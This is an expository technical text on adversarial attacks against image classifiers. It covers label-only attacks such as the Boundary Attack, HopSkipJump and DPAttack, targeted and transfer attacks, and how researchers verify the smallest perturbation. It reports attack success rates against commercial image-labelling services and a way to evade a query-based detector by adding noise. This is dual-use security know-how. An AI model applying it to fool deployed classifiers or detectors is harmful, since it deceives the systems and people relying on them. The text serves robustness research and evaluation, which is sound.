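A small change to an image usually leaves its predicted label the same, so finite differences are zero and uninformative except near the decision boundary. A label-only attack therefore starts with an image that the model already misclassifies, however different it looks from the original, and moves it towards the original.

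If some point along a direction d is misclassified, the attacker can use binary search to find the distance r(d) at which the label changes. The search tests the midpoint between that point and the original image, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats on that half. Ten queries narrow an interval of length 1 to about 0.001. The minimal perturbation lies in the direction with the smallest r(d).

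Suppose the boundary is flat and its nearest point is at distance R. Moving a distance r in direction d brings the image closer to the boundary by only r times the cosine of the angle between d and the boundary's normal, the direction at right angles to it. The label changes when this product reaches R, so

r(d) = R / cos(angle between d and the normal)

In the linear example, R is 0.4 and the normal is (0.6, 0.8). Changing only the second value gives a cosine of 0.8 and a distance of 0.5, while changing only the first gives a cosine of 0.6 and a distance of about 0.67. The distance grows sharply as the angle between the direction of change and the normal approaches 90 degrees, as the table shows for R = 0.5.

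| Angle to the normal | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|
| 0° | 0.50 |
| 30° | 0.58 |
| 60° | 1.00 |
| 80° | 2.88 |
| 89° | 28.6 |

The last row is typical of a random direction. With 3,072 input values, as in a CIFAR-10 image, the cosine between a random direction and the normal is typically about 1/√3,072, or 0.018, an angle of 89°. At more than 90°, the direction leads away from the boundary and never reaches it. A binary search along a random direction that does reach the boundary therefore gives a valid adversarial example but a poor estimate of the minimum.

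### The Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack as the first effective label-only attack for deep networks on ordinary photographs. It starts from an image of random noise that the model places in a different class from the original. Each iteration then has two steps:

- Move in a random direction while staying at the same distance from the original image. Undo the move if the model gives the original label again.
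- If the first step succeeded, move slightly closer to the original. Again, undo the move if the original label returns.

The attack walks randomly along the boundary, moving inward where it can and adjusting its step sizes. A flat boundary divides a small neighbourhood roughly in half, so about 50% of the sideways moves should succeed. If far fewer do, the boundary curves too much at that scale, and the attack shortens the sideways step. It also shortens the inward step when too few inward moves succeed, and it stops when even tiny inward steps fail.

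The results were close to those of white-box attacks. Brendel and colleagues reported squared changes averaged over the input values, and the table shows these converted to median Euclidean lengths. FGSM used the smallest ε that worked for each image.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 5.7 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| DeepFool | 1.84 | 0.13 | 0.11 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.31 | 0.15 | 0.18 |
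| Boundary Attack | 1.68 | 0.13 | 0.12 |

The Boundary Attack's main drawback was the number of queries it needed. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, it used an average of 1.2 million per image, which would take 11 hours at 1,800 queries a minute. The Carlini–Wagner attack needed 16,000 forward passes and as many backward passes, and DeepFool needed only 7 forward and 37 backward passes. Attackers who don't need the smallest perturbation can stop much earlier. In one example, about 10,000 queries produced an image that was clearly a cat, although the network still classified it as a Dalmatian.

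Perturbations this small may also be impossible to send to a real service. A length of 0.12 on an ImageNet photograph is about 0.0003 per input value, less than a tenth of an 8-bit brightness step, so rounding would erase most of the change.

Brendel and colleagues also attacked two commercial Clarifai models that recognised brands and celebrities. Some perturbations were as small as those on ImageNet, but most changed each value by roughly 3% to 10% of the brightness range, which left slightly visible noise in some images.

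Defensive distillation defeated gradient attacks by saturating the softmax, which doesn't affect the predicted labels. The Boundary Attack uses only those labels, and the median length of its perturbations rose only from 1.68 to 1.81 on a distilled MNIST network and from 0.13 to 0.20 on CIFAR-10.

### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack discards every move that restores the original label. Chen and colleagues realised that these failures also carry information, because they show which directions lead back across the boundary. Their attack, HopSkipJump, uses both outcomes to estimate the normal. It also starts from a misclassified image, usually the original blended with enough random noise to change its label, and repeats four steps:

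1. Run a binary search between the misclassified image and the original, and stop just on the misclassified side of the boundary.
2. Make many tiny random moves of equal length from this point and query the label after each one. Add up the directions that keep the image misclassified and subtract those that don't.
3. Step in the resulting direction. If this restores the original label, halve the step until the image stays misclassified.
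4. Return to step 1.

Step 2 is a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random samples. Suppose the true normal is (0.6, 0.8) and the attacker tries the directions (1, 0), (0, −1) and (−0.6, 0.8). The first and third keep the image misclassified and the second doesn't, so the attacker adds the first and third and subtracts the second, which gives (1, 0) − (0, −1) + (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, 1.8). In this example, three labels give a direction within 25° of the normal.

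Larger images need far more samples. HopSkipJump starts with 100 random moves and increases the number in proportion to the square root of the iteration number. On a flat boundary, the direction estimated from 100 labels has an expected cosine with the normal of about 0.27 for MNIST, 0.14 for CIFAR-10 and 0.02 for ImageNet.

Even a poor estimate helps if the starting direction is worse. In the earlier case with R = 0.5, a random direction on CIFAR-10 reaches the boundary at a distance of about 28. HopSkipJump's first step is as long as the current distance. If the boundary were flat and pixel values had no limits, a step with a cosine of 0.14, followed by a binary search, would bring the image to within about 4.4 of the original.

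If the random moves are too long, the boundary's curvature distorts the estimate, and if they are too short, they never cross the boundary because the binary search ends slightly to one side of it. Chen and colleagues therefore scale the moves according to the current distance and the number of input values. They also subtract the average answer, which reduces the noise when most samples fall on one side.

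Chen and colleagues proved that, for two-class models with a smooth boundary, a version of the attack that uses exact gradients converges to a point where the line from the original image meets the boundary at a right angle. The minimal ℓ2 perturbation ends at such a point, but a longer one can too, so the proof does not guarantee that the attack finds the minimum.

The table gives the median ℓ2 distances for untargeted attacks. Opt is an earlier attack that searches for the direction with the smallest r(d).

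| Data | Attack | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Boundary Attack | 6.14 | 5.45 | 1.50 |
| MNIST | Opt | 6.79 | 3.76 | 2.07 |
| MNIST | HopSkipJump | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Boundary Attack | 2.78 | 2.34 | 0.27 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | Opt | 2.07 | 0.77 | 0.29 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | HopSkipJump | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | Boundary Attack | 36.86 | 31.95 | 2.71 |
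| ImageNet, ResNet | Opt | 33.60 | 13.91 | 5.26 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | HopSkipJump | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 |

On MNIST, HopSkipJump's advantage over the Boundary Attack had almost disappeared by 20,000 queries, so it mainly saved time. On ImageNet, HopSkipJump was still improving after 25,000 queries. Its median perturbation of 0.84 at 20,000 queries is seven times the 0.12 that Brendel and colleagues obtained with 1.2 million queries, although the two studies used different images.

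Chen and colleagues write that untargeted HopSkipJump matched white-box attacks on ImageNet after 10,000 to 15,000 queries. The white-box attacks in this comparison had to cause a chosen misclassification, which is harder than causing any misclassification, so the result overstates how close HopSkipJump came to untargeted white-box attacks.

### Label-only attacks in 2026

Recent ℓ∞ attacks simplify the search by changing every input value by the same amount, so the attacker only has to choose the sign of each change. The RayS attack flips these signs in blocks, starting with large ones, and keeps a flip if it brings the boundary closer. It measures this distance by binary search, which takes many queries. *ADBA* (2024) instead tests two directions at the same distance. If only one causes a misclassification, the attack selects that direction without locating either boundary exactly.

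Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, improved the starting direction with DPAttack. Without querying the model, it generates random patterns whose mix of coarse and fine detail matches that of the image. On ResNet-50, these patterns reached the boundary at an average ℓ∞ distance of 0.078, compared with 0.32 to 0.36 for random noise. DPAttack then flips groups of neighbouring values that have the same sign, which preserves the pattern's structure.

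The table shows the share of 200 ImageNet photographs for which each attack found an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05. The DPAttack results are for the version that chooses its pattern's block size separately for each image.

| Attack | 50 queries | 100 queries | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 6.0% | 15.0% | 20.5% | 21.0% |
| RayS | 16.5% | 25.0% | 89.5% | 100% |
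| ADBA | 22.5% | 49.5% | 93.5% | 100% |
| DPAttack | 55.0% | 66.0% | 97.5% | 100% |

The HopSkipJump figures look too low. Chen and colleagues reported a median ℓ∞ distance of 0.017 after 5,000 queries on the same type of network, so at least half of their perturbations were well under 0.05. Liu and colleagues may have run HopSkipJump with unsuitable settings, such as those for ℓ2. Their comparison of DPAttack with RayS and ADBA is more informative, and DPAttack's advantage over those attacks is largest below 100 queries.

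DPAttack also worked on commercial image-labelling services. Within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.05, it succeeded on all test images for Imagga and Google, 90% for Baidu and 75% for Tencent, with median query counts of 21 to 23. ADBA's success rates ranged from 33% to 83%.

These counts are tiny compared with the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries, but DPAttack stops once the perturbation is within 0.05, whereas the Boundary Attack continues until it can't get closer to the original input. On another ImageNet network, Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack needed an average ℓ∞ change of only 0.004. The few dozen queries that can now fool some services therefore aren't necessarily enough to find the minimum perturbation.

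Models trained to resist attacks remain much harder to fool when the attacker sees only the predicted labels. With 1,000 queries and the same distance limit on ImageNet, the best version of DPAttack succeeded on 50.5% of images, compared with 45.0% for ADBA. On CIFAR-10, the highest success rate was 22.5%.

The starting direction matters even more when the attacker wants the model to predict a particular wrong class. In *GuidedRay*, Yuan, Shen and colleagues (2026) derived sign directions on ImageNet by comparing the original image with another one. 10% of the directions reached the desired class at some distance when the other image belonged to that class, compared with 0.5% when it didn't.

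Defenders can also detect an attack from its queries, since it sends many nearly identical images. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Blacklight, which does this, caught HopSkipJump, RayS and ADBA on every image, on average within the first nine queries. It caught DPAttack on more than three-quarters of images. After the researchers added random noise to the queries, Blacklight detected none of the attacks, and DPAttack fooled the network on 43% of images within 100 queries.

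## Any wrong class or a chosen class

For each wrong class t, let Dₜ be the size of the targeted minimum, the smallest perturbation that makes the classifier output t. The size of the untargeted minimum is then

D = the smallest Dₜ over all classes t other than the current one

Let D be the size of the smallest perturbation that causes any misclassification, and Dₜ the size of the smallest one that produces wrong class t. D equals the smallest Dₜ. Any perturbation that changes the prediction produces some wrong class t, so it can't be smaller than Dₜ. The smallest perturbation for each t also changes the prediction, so D can't be larger than any Dₜ. This holds under every norm, with or without limits on pixel values. If an attacker accepts only some wrong classes, the smallest perturbation that works has the size of the smallest Dₜ among those classes.

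In the earlier linear example, the input belongs to class A. It is 0.4 from the boundary with B and 1 from the nearest point where C's score equals A's. The untargeted minimum is 0.4, which is also the targeted minimum for B. The targeted minimum for C is about 1.03, the length of the perturbation (1, −0.25). Raising the first value by 1 makes C tie with A but puts B ahead of both, so the attacker must also lower the second value by 0.25 to make C tie for first place. The linear formula therefore gives the exact distance for the nearest class but only a lower bound for the others, because a third class may outscore the target at the point where the target ties with the original class.

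### Why an untargeted search can return a larger change

The smallest perturbation that causes any misclassification is never larger than the smallest one that produces a chosen wrong class, but attacks on deep networks only approximate these minima. An untargeted attack can therefore return a larger perturbation than a targeted attack on the same image.

This can happen even with a linear classifier. Suppose an untargeted attack takes small steps, each reducing A's margin over its strongest rival. C is the strongest rival at first, so the attack raises the first value. Once that value has risen by 0.5, B catches up with C, and the attack turns towards B. It crosses the boundary at (0.56, 0.08), with a perturbation of length 0.57. A targeted attack on B would go straight to (0.24, 0.32), with a perturbation of length 0.40.

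Some attacks would correct this by moving back towards the original input, but they can still end up on the wrong part of the boundary. In a linear classifier, the inputs assigned to one class form a convex region, meaning that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it. A search for the nearest point of a convex region can't get stuck in a local minimum. The misclassified inputs together surround A's region and usually don't form a convex set, so an untargeted search may stop at the boundary with one class when the boundary with another is closer. The class regions of deep networks need not be convex, so targeted searches can get stuck too, but trying several targets at least makes the search explore different parts of the boundary.

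### The easiest, average and hardest target

Carlini and Wagner measured how much the choice of target class affects the size of the change, using 1,000 images from each of three datasets. For each image, they recorded the smallest and largest changes across all the targets they tried. On ImageNet, they tried 100 random classes. The "average" column gives the mean change for one randomly chosen target.

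| Norm | Data | Easiest target | Average target | Hardest target | Hardest ÷ easiest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | MNIST | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 3.9 |
| ℓ0 | CIFAR-10 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 | 4.1 |
| ℓ0 | ImageNet | 48 | 410 | 5,200 | 108 |
| ℓ2 | MNIST | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 | 1.9 |
| ℓ2 | CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 | 3.0 |
| ℓ2 | ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 | 6.9 |
| ℓ∞ | MNIST | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 1.8 |
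| ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10 | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 | 2.1 |
| ℓ∞ | ImageNet | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 | 2.5 |

The gap is widest on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, while the other two datasets have ten each. More classes give an attacker more chances to find a close class or choose a distant one. But the number of classes can't be the only cause, since the ℓ2 gap is wider on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST. The ImageNet network also differs from the others in architecture and image size.

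The true gap on ImageNet is probably wider than the measured one, because a random sample of 100 classes includes the nearest of the 999 wrong classes only about 10% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the network classified only 80% of test images correctly, and the easiest-target average appears to count the other 20% as needing no change. Excluding those images would raise the average from 0.17 to about 0.21 and reduce the ℓ2 ratio from 3.0 to about 2.4.

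Under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, even the hardest targets usually required changes too small to see. One exception was turning a 7 into a 6 on MNIST, which left visible marks. Under ℓ0, the changes to MNIST digits were noticeable. Carlini and Wagner's claim that flipping the lowest bit of each pixel's brightness can give an ImageNet photograph any desired label is too broad. Flipping that bit changes a value by 1/255, or about 0.004, which matches the average change for the easiest target, but the average was 0.006 for a random target and 0.01 for the hardest.

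DeepFool's untargeted search can return perturbations well above the minimum size. In the same tests, its average ℓ2 perturbation on MNIST was larger than the Carlini–Wagner attack needed to reach a random target class. On CIFAR-10, it was larger than that attack needed even for the hardest target class, although the gap may partly reflect how DeepFool was implemented.

Weak attacks can make a chosen class seem much harder to reach than it is. On ImageNet photographs, FGSM succeeded every time with the easiest target class, 2% of the time with a random one, and never with the hardest. Iterative FGSM succeeded on 98% of the photographs even with the hardest target. Adversarial examples for those targets did exist, then, and FGSM missed them mostly because it takes only one step.

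An attack that often fails can also make hard targets look easy if researchers average only its successful perturbations. When Carlini and Wagner used the margin between probabilities as the penalty on MNIST, the success rate fell from 80% for the easiest target to 44% for a random one and 18% for the hardest. The mean length of the successful perturbations also fell, from 4.55 for the easiest target to 2.93 for the hardest, because the attack failed on most of the difficult images and the average excluded them.

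### Aiming at one class to find any error

Because the untargeted minimum is the smallest of the targeted minima, an attacker can search for it by trying several targets and keeping the closest misclassified input. Scionis and colleagues count any wrong class as a success, so the target only guides the search. If an attack aimed at class C crosses into class B's region on the way, the attacker keeps that result.

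Trying every class takes a lot of computation when there are many classes. According to Melamed and colleagues, a complete AutoAttack run on one image takes 9,727 forward and backward passes through the network. About 47% of these go to targeted attacks on the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. AutoAttack's targeted version of APGD needs 200 passes per class, so trying all 999 wrong classes on ImageNet would take 199,800 passes for that attack alone.

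Scionis and colleagues used a selection procedure to set how much of a fixed query budget went to targeted runs, counting each forward or backward pass as one query. At each step, the procedure added a new run or extended an existing one, whichever most improved the results per query on a set of training models. The options were ordinary untargeted runs, untargeted restarts from random points, and runs aimed at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. Their table of the resulting attack suites gives these totals for a budget of 12,000 queries.

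| Norm | First untargeted runs | Random restarts | Targeted runs | Targeted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | 1,800 | 5,000 | 5,200 | 43% |
| ℓ1 | 2,700 | 9,300 | 0 | 0% |
| ℓ2 | 3,300 | 4,000 | 4,700 | 39% |
| ℓ∞ | 3,200 | 8,700 | 100 | 0.8% |

With a budget of 4,000 queries, the procedure allocated none to targeted runs under any norm. With 8,000, it allocated 35% of the budget to them under ℓ0, 28% under ℓ2 and nothing under the other two norms. Targeting was therefore most useful after improvements to the search that took fewer queries had been exhausted, and only under some norms.

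The choice of algorithm doesn't fully explain the difference between norms. One attack in the pool, PDPGD, received 2,000 targeted queries under ℓ0, but only untargeted ones under ℓ1 and ℓ∞. The lack of targeted queries under ℓ1 shows only that the procedure rated other runs as a better use of queries, not that targeting is useless there. The procedure ranked target classes by score, and a run aimed at a lower-ranked class could never receive more queries than one aimed at a higher-ranked class. A better ranking might have made targeted runs more worthwhile.

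Melamed and colleagues' MALT ranks the 100 highest-scoring wrong classes by margin divided by the length of the gradient difference, then uses APGD to target the first nine. DeepFool and FAB use the same linear estimate but recalculate it as the image changes, while MALT ranks the classes only once, at the original image.

The ranking adds only 100 gradient calculations to the 1,800 passes for the nine attacks. One model's measured robust accuracy stayed at 59.84% when MALT considered all the ImageNet classes instead of the top 100. On four CIFAR-100 models, which distinguish 100 classes, robust accuracy measured with MALT was between 0 and 0.07 percentage points lower than with AutoAttack, and MALT ran 3.4 to 3.9 times as fast. On both datasets, MALT succeeded on every image on which AutoAttack succeeded.

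A good target doesn't make up for a weaker attack. With FAB instead of APGD, MALT's ranking left the same ImageNet model with 60.64% robust accuracy, compared with 59.90% under AutoAttack. All these tests used fixed ℓ∞ budgets, so they don't show how much the ranking would shorten minimal perturbations. MALT also divides by the Euclidean length of the gradient difference, as the linear formula requires for ℓ2. For ℓ∞, the formula uses the ℓ1 norm instead, which could rank some classes differently.

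### Transfer to another model

The two goals differ much more when the attacker makes an adversarial example on one model and uses it on another. An untargeted example transfers if it crosses any boundary of the second model, but a targeted example has to fall in the region of one particular class, which may have a different shape or position in that model. In the linear example, the smallest perturbation that reaches C ends at a point where all three classes tie, so a slightly different classifier could output any of them.

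Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, compared untargeted and targeted adversarial examples on five ImageNet networks. They chose 100 photographs that all five classified correctly and, for each, hand-picked a target label far in meaning from the correct one. They then measured how often a second network, not used to make the example, still gave the correct label for untargeted examples and how often it gave the target label for targeted ones.

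Untargeted examples made on one network with an iterative optimiser fooled a second network 61% to 95% of the time. Targeted examples made with existing methods almost never led the second network to predict the target label. The untargeted perturbations were far from minimal, with a root-mean-square change of about 23 on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Their Euclidean length was about 35, roughly a hundred times the average of 0.32 that Carlini and Wagner found for the easiest target on another ImageNet network. Perturbations with a root-mean-square change below 2 fooled the original network but transferred poorly.

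Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different networks were almost at right angles, although their decision boundaries aligned well. This alignment helps explain why a large untargeted change can fool more than one network.

Liu and colleagues attacked several networks at once to make targeted examples transfer. In the objective given by the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the attacker minimises a penalty on the perturbation's size plus the negative logarithm of a weighted sum of the probabilities that the networks assign to the target class. Liu and colleagues set the size penalty to zero in their experiments with iterative optimisation. A large proportion of the resulting targeted examples transferred to networks outside the group. Some also fooled Clarifai's commercial image service, although the researchers did not know its model, training data or list of labels.

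This method did less well in later tests on a wider range of networks. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) compared transfer attacks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates on five networks that the attackers had no access to. Four were vision transformers, a newer type that processes an image as a set of patches, and one was an adversarially trained network.

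| Attack | Goal | ViT | PiT | Visformer | Swin | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble attack introduced by Liu and colleagues | Any wrong class | 32.2% | 52.6% | 67.5% | 65.3% | 43.4% |
| Same attack | Chosen class | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.9% | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Everywhere Attack | Chosen class | 23.0% | 46.0% | 72.6% | 54.7% | 0.2% |
| M3D | Chosen class | 32.5% | 35.8% | 76.4% | 60.5% | 0.2% |
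| L2T | Chosen class | 41.5% | 75.3% | 93.6% | 84.3% | 0.2% |

The ensemble attack often caused an error on the transformers, but almost never the intended one. Liu and colleagues got their better results on convolutional networks, which are older and more similar to one another. Their untargeted examples also had a root-mean-square change of about 23, while the 2026 budget limits the change in each brightness value to 16.

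Targeted transfer to undefended networks is no longer rare with the newer methods. The Everywhere Attack divides the image into small regions and aims at the target from all of them. M3D trains a separate network to generate perturbations. L2T, which was designed for untargeted attacks, transforms the image before each gradient calculation. In tests by Wang and colleagues, L2T had a higher success rate than the Everywhere Attack on all four transformers and averaged 56.6% over all the networks tested, compared with 41.3% for the Everywhere Attack. These results contradict their claims that, among methods that transform images, those designed for targeted attacks generally do better, and that the Everywhere Attack leads on nearly all models.

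Adversarial training stopped nearly all targeted transfer in these tests, but the comparison with untargeted transfer is misleading. Wang and colleagues count every wrong label as an untargeted success, including any mistakes the network would have made on the unaltered photograph. Even the least transferable attacks appeared to succeed about 40% of the time on the adversarially trained network, so many of those errors probably had nothing to do with the attack. Ordinary mistakes add little to the targeted success rate, because with 1,000 classes they rarely match the attacker's target.

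Targeted transfer is easier with fewer classes and more similar networks. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested perturbations that work on many images, using several CIFAR-10 networks with the same ResNet18 architecture. Perturbations aimed at a chosen class succeeded on new networks about as often as on the networks used to make them, or slightly less often. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, so a random error lands on a given target one time in nine, compared with one in 999 on ImageNet. The shared architecture probably helped too.

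### What the two goals mean in practice

An untargeted attack succeeds whether the mistake is serious or trivial. If a photograph shows one dog breed, naming a similar breed counts as much as calling the dog a lorry, though confusing the breeds may harm no one. The closest wrong class may well be a similar one, so a small untargeted minimum doesn't show that an equally small change could cause a serious mistake.

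An attacker with a specific goal usually needs a particular wrong output. Suppose a malware detector sorts files into several malicious families and one harmless class. Moving a file from one malicious family to another doesn't get it past the detector, so the relevant distance is the targeted minimum for the harmless class, which may be much larger than the untargeted minimum.

For a defender, the untargeted minimum is the safer measure because it covers every target. If no change of size 0.5 or less can cause a misclassification, then none can produce a particular wrong class. But even if no change of that size can produce one particular wrong class, some change may still produce another.

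With two classes, there is only one wrong class to choose, so the two minima are equal. Carlini and Wagner mention malware that an attacker alters slightly so that a detector labels it benign. If the detector's only outputs are "malicious" and "benign", the smallest change that causes any error is also the smallest one that makes the detector label the malware benign.

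## Proving how small the smallest perturbation is

Attacks give only upper bounds on the minimal perturbation. Showing that no perturbation below some size causes a misclassification requires a proof that covers all of the infinitely many inputs within that distance. Researchers call that distance a certified radius, and it is a lower bound on the minimum. If an attack succeeds with a change of 0.12 and a proof rules out every change below 0.10, the minimum lies between the two.

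### From a network to a set of constraints

Programs that search for such proofs are called verifiers. Exact verifiers rely on the structure of ReLU networks, in which each unit is either off, with an output of zero, or on, with an output equal to its input. Fixing the state of every unit leaves only weighted sums. Linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints, can then find the smallest ℓ1 or ℓ∞ perturbation for that pattern of states. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) uses the same reduction to linear programming for networks with no non-linear units. The difficulty is that n units have up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

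Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, represent each choice by a variable a, which is 0 for off and 1 for on. If the unit's input z lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, its output y must satisfy

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

When a is 0, the first and third conditions force y to be 0. When a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z. Together with the limits on pixel values and the requirement that a wrong class has the highest score, these conditions form a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver can minimise the size of the perturbation directly.

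The solver rarely has to try every pattern, because most units can't change state within a small distance of the image. If a unit's input is 2 and no allowed perturbation lowers it by more than 1.5, the unit stays on and needs no variable. In one MNIST network with 48,064 ReLU units, Tjeng and colleagues found that on average only 312 might change state within an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1. The number of such units affects the running time more than the size of the network does. Two networks with 4,804 units each, which differed only in how they were trained, averaged 121 and 546 units that might change state and took 3.5 and 136 seconds per image.

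*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, by letting a ReLU unit's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input. The algorithm repairs these inconsistencies one at a time and splits a unit into its on and off cases only when repairs aren't enough. It determines whether there is a misclassified input within ℓ∞ distance ε of a given input, and returns one if there is.

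Binary search over ε then narrows the range containing the minimum. Katz and colleagues tried several values of ε on a network from ACAS Xu, a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones, with five inputs and 300 ReLU units. For one input, Reluplex found an adversarial example at ε = 0.05 and proved that none existed at 0.025, so the minimum lay between those values. Five more queries would narrow the interval to less than 0.001. Proofs took much longer at larger ε. For another input, Reluplex needed 6 seconds at ε = 0.01 and about four hours at ε = 0.1.

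### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that it is NP-complete to decide, in general, whether some input within given linear limits produces an output within other linear limits. Searching for an adversarial example within an ℓ∞ budget is one case of this problem.

The proof translates a well-known hard problem, 3-SAT, into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or x₂ or x₃". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a ReLU unit can compute a clause as

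1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

which is 1 if at least one variable is 1, and 0 otherwise. The sum over n clauses reaches n only if all of them hold. Extra units keep each input close to 0 or 1. A fast method for verifying every network would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly, and nobody has found a way to do that.

*Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) repaired flaws in the original proof. One flaw was in the argument that a "yes" answer is easy to check. The argument relied on being given a satisfying input, but *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) points out that writing down a real number may take unlimited space. The repaired result holds even for networks with a single layer.

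NP-completeness describes the worst case, so a particular network may still be easy to verify. Tjeng and colleagues ran their verifier on a network with 107,496 units and reached their time limit on only 0.31% of images. NP-completeness also doesn't rule out attacks that usually come close to the minimum. It does explain why proofs are harder to obtain than counterexamples. Running the network once confirms an adversarial example, but no known method always gives a short proof that none exists.

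### How close attacks come to the proven minimum

In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) used Reluplex to check how close the Carlini–Wagner attack comes to the smallest perturbation. They trained a small MNIST network with three layers of 24 hidden units and 97% accuracy, and a second version with adversarial training. They aimed the attack at each of the nine wrong classes for ten digits, giving 90 cases per network and norm. Starting from the attack's result, they ran a binary search until the interval containing the smallest distance was narrower than 0.001. The table covers only the cases that Reluplex finished.

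| Network | Norm | Cases finished | Mean size, attack | Mean size, proven minimum | Average reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 11.6% |
| Ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 34.9% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 11.6% |
| Adversarially trained | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6.3% |

The attack usually found a perturbation close to the smallest possible, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller. Carlini and colleagues attribute these gaps to local minima. When they started the attack a small step towards the proven minimum, it found that minimum, but random starting points helped little.

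The gaps may be larger in the cases Reluplex did not finish. On the ordinary network under ℓ∞, the attack's mean distance was 0.042 in the finished cases and 0.063 over all 90, so Reluplex tended to finish where the minimum was small. The study also used only 72 hidden units and ten digits, so it provides little evidence about how far attacks fall short on large networks.

Proven distances give firmer evidence about adversarial training because they don't depend on how good the attack is. In the 35 ℓ∞ cases that finished on both networks, adversarial training raised the mean minimum distance from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2. It reduced the minimum in seven of the 35, by 12.8% on average.

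Tjeng and colleagues checked a fixed-budget attack, PGD, against exact answers for every MNIST test image. The table shows four networks with the same architecture, each trained for a different ℓ∞ budget.

| ε | Errors without an attack | Errors found with PGD | True errors | Upper limit from earlier proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
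| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At ε = 0.4, PGD missed a fifth of the errors. It was most likely to miss an image whose minimal perturbation was only slightly smaller than ε. The earlier proofs overestimated the number of errors by more than PGD underestimated it.

### The margin divided by the steepest slope

A researcher who can't wait for an exact answer can settle for a lower bound that may be well below the true minimum. The simplest one depends on how fast the margin can fall. Let m(x) be the margin of the current class over a rival, and let L be a number such that

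|m(x + δ) − m(x)| ≤ L‖δ‖

for every perturbation δ under consideration. L is called a Lipschitz constant. A perturbation that closes the margin changes it by m(x), so m(x) ≤ L‖δ‖, and therefore

‖δ‖ ≥ m(x) / L

The smallest of these values over all rival classes is a certified radius. If the margin is smooth, L can be the largest dual norm of its gradient in the region. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so its bound equals the exact distance to the decision boundary.

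In the earlier example with margin 1 − u(1 + v), the gradient varies with the input. Its length at the starting point (0, 0) is 1, and dividing the margin by this length gives an estimated distance of 1, but the true ℓ2 minimum is 0.82. Within a distance R of the start, the gradient's length can reach 1 + R. The proof covers only that region, so it certifies the smaller of R and 1/(1 + R). This certified distance is largest when R ≈ 0.62, where it is also about 0.62. FMN found an adversarial perturbation of length 0.844 in six iterations, so the minimum must lie between 0.62 and 0.844.

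For a deep network, multiplying the norms of all the weight matrices gives a valid L, but often a very large one. For example, a network that computes ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) always outputs x, so its slope is 1. But each of its two weight matrices has norm √2, so the product is 2. Ten such networks in a row still output x, while the product grows to 1,024. The certified radius would then be 1,024 times too small.

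### CLEVER estimates the bound

CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues introduced in 2018, estimates L by sampling. It computes the margin's gradient at batches of random points near the image and keeps the largest gradient norm from each batch. It then fits a distribution from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to these largest norms and uses the distribution's upper limit as the estimate of L. The score is the margin divided by this estimate, or the radius of the sampled region if that is smaller.

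If the samples miss the steepest places, the estimate of L can be too low and the score can exceed the true minimum. Suppose the margin of a 784-pixel image is 1 and its gradient has length 0.001, but the margin drops sharply once the image moves 0.5 in one direction. A random perturbation of length 5 typically moves the image only about 0.18 in that direction (5/√784). Nearly all samples would fall in the flat region, and CLEVER could return a score of 5 although a change of just over 0.5 is enough to cause misclassification.

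Goodfellow objected in 2018 that the gradient masking that misleads attacks also misleads CLEVER, and that an estimated lower bound is not a lower bound. An evaluator who knows what causes the masking can replace that part of the network with a smooth approximation before measuring gradients, but the result is still an estimate.

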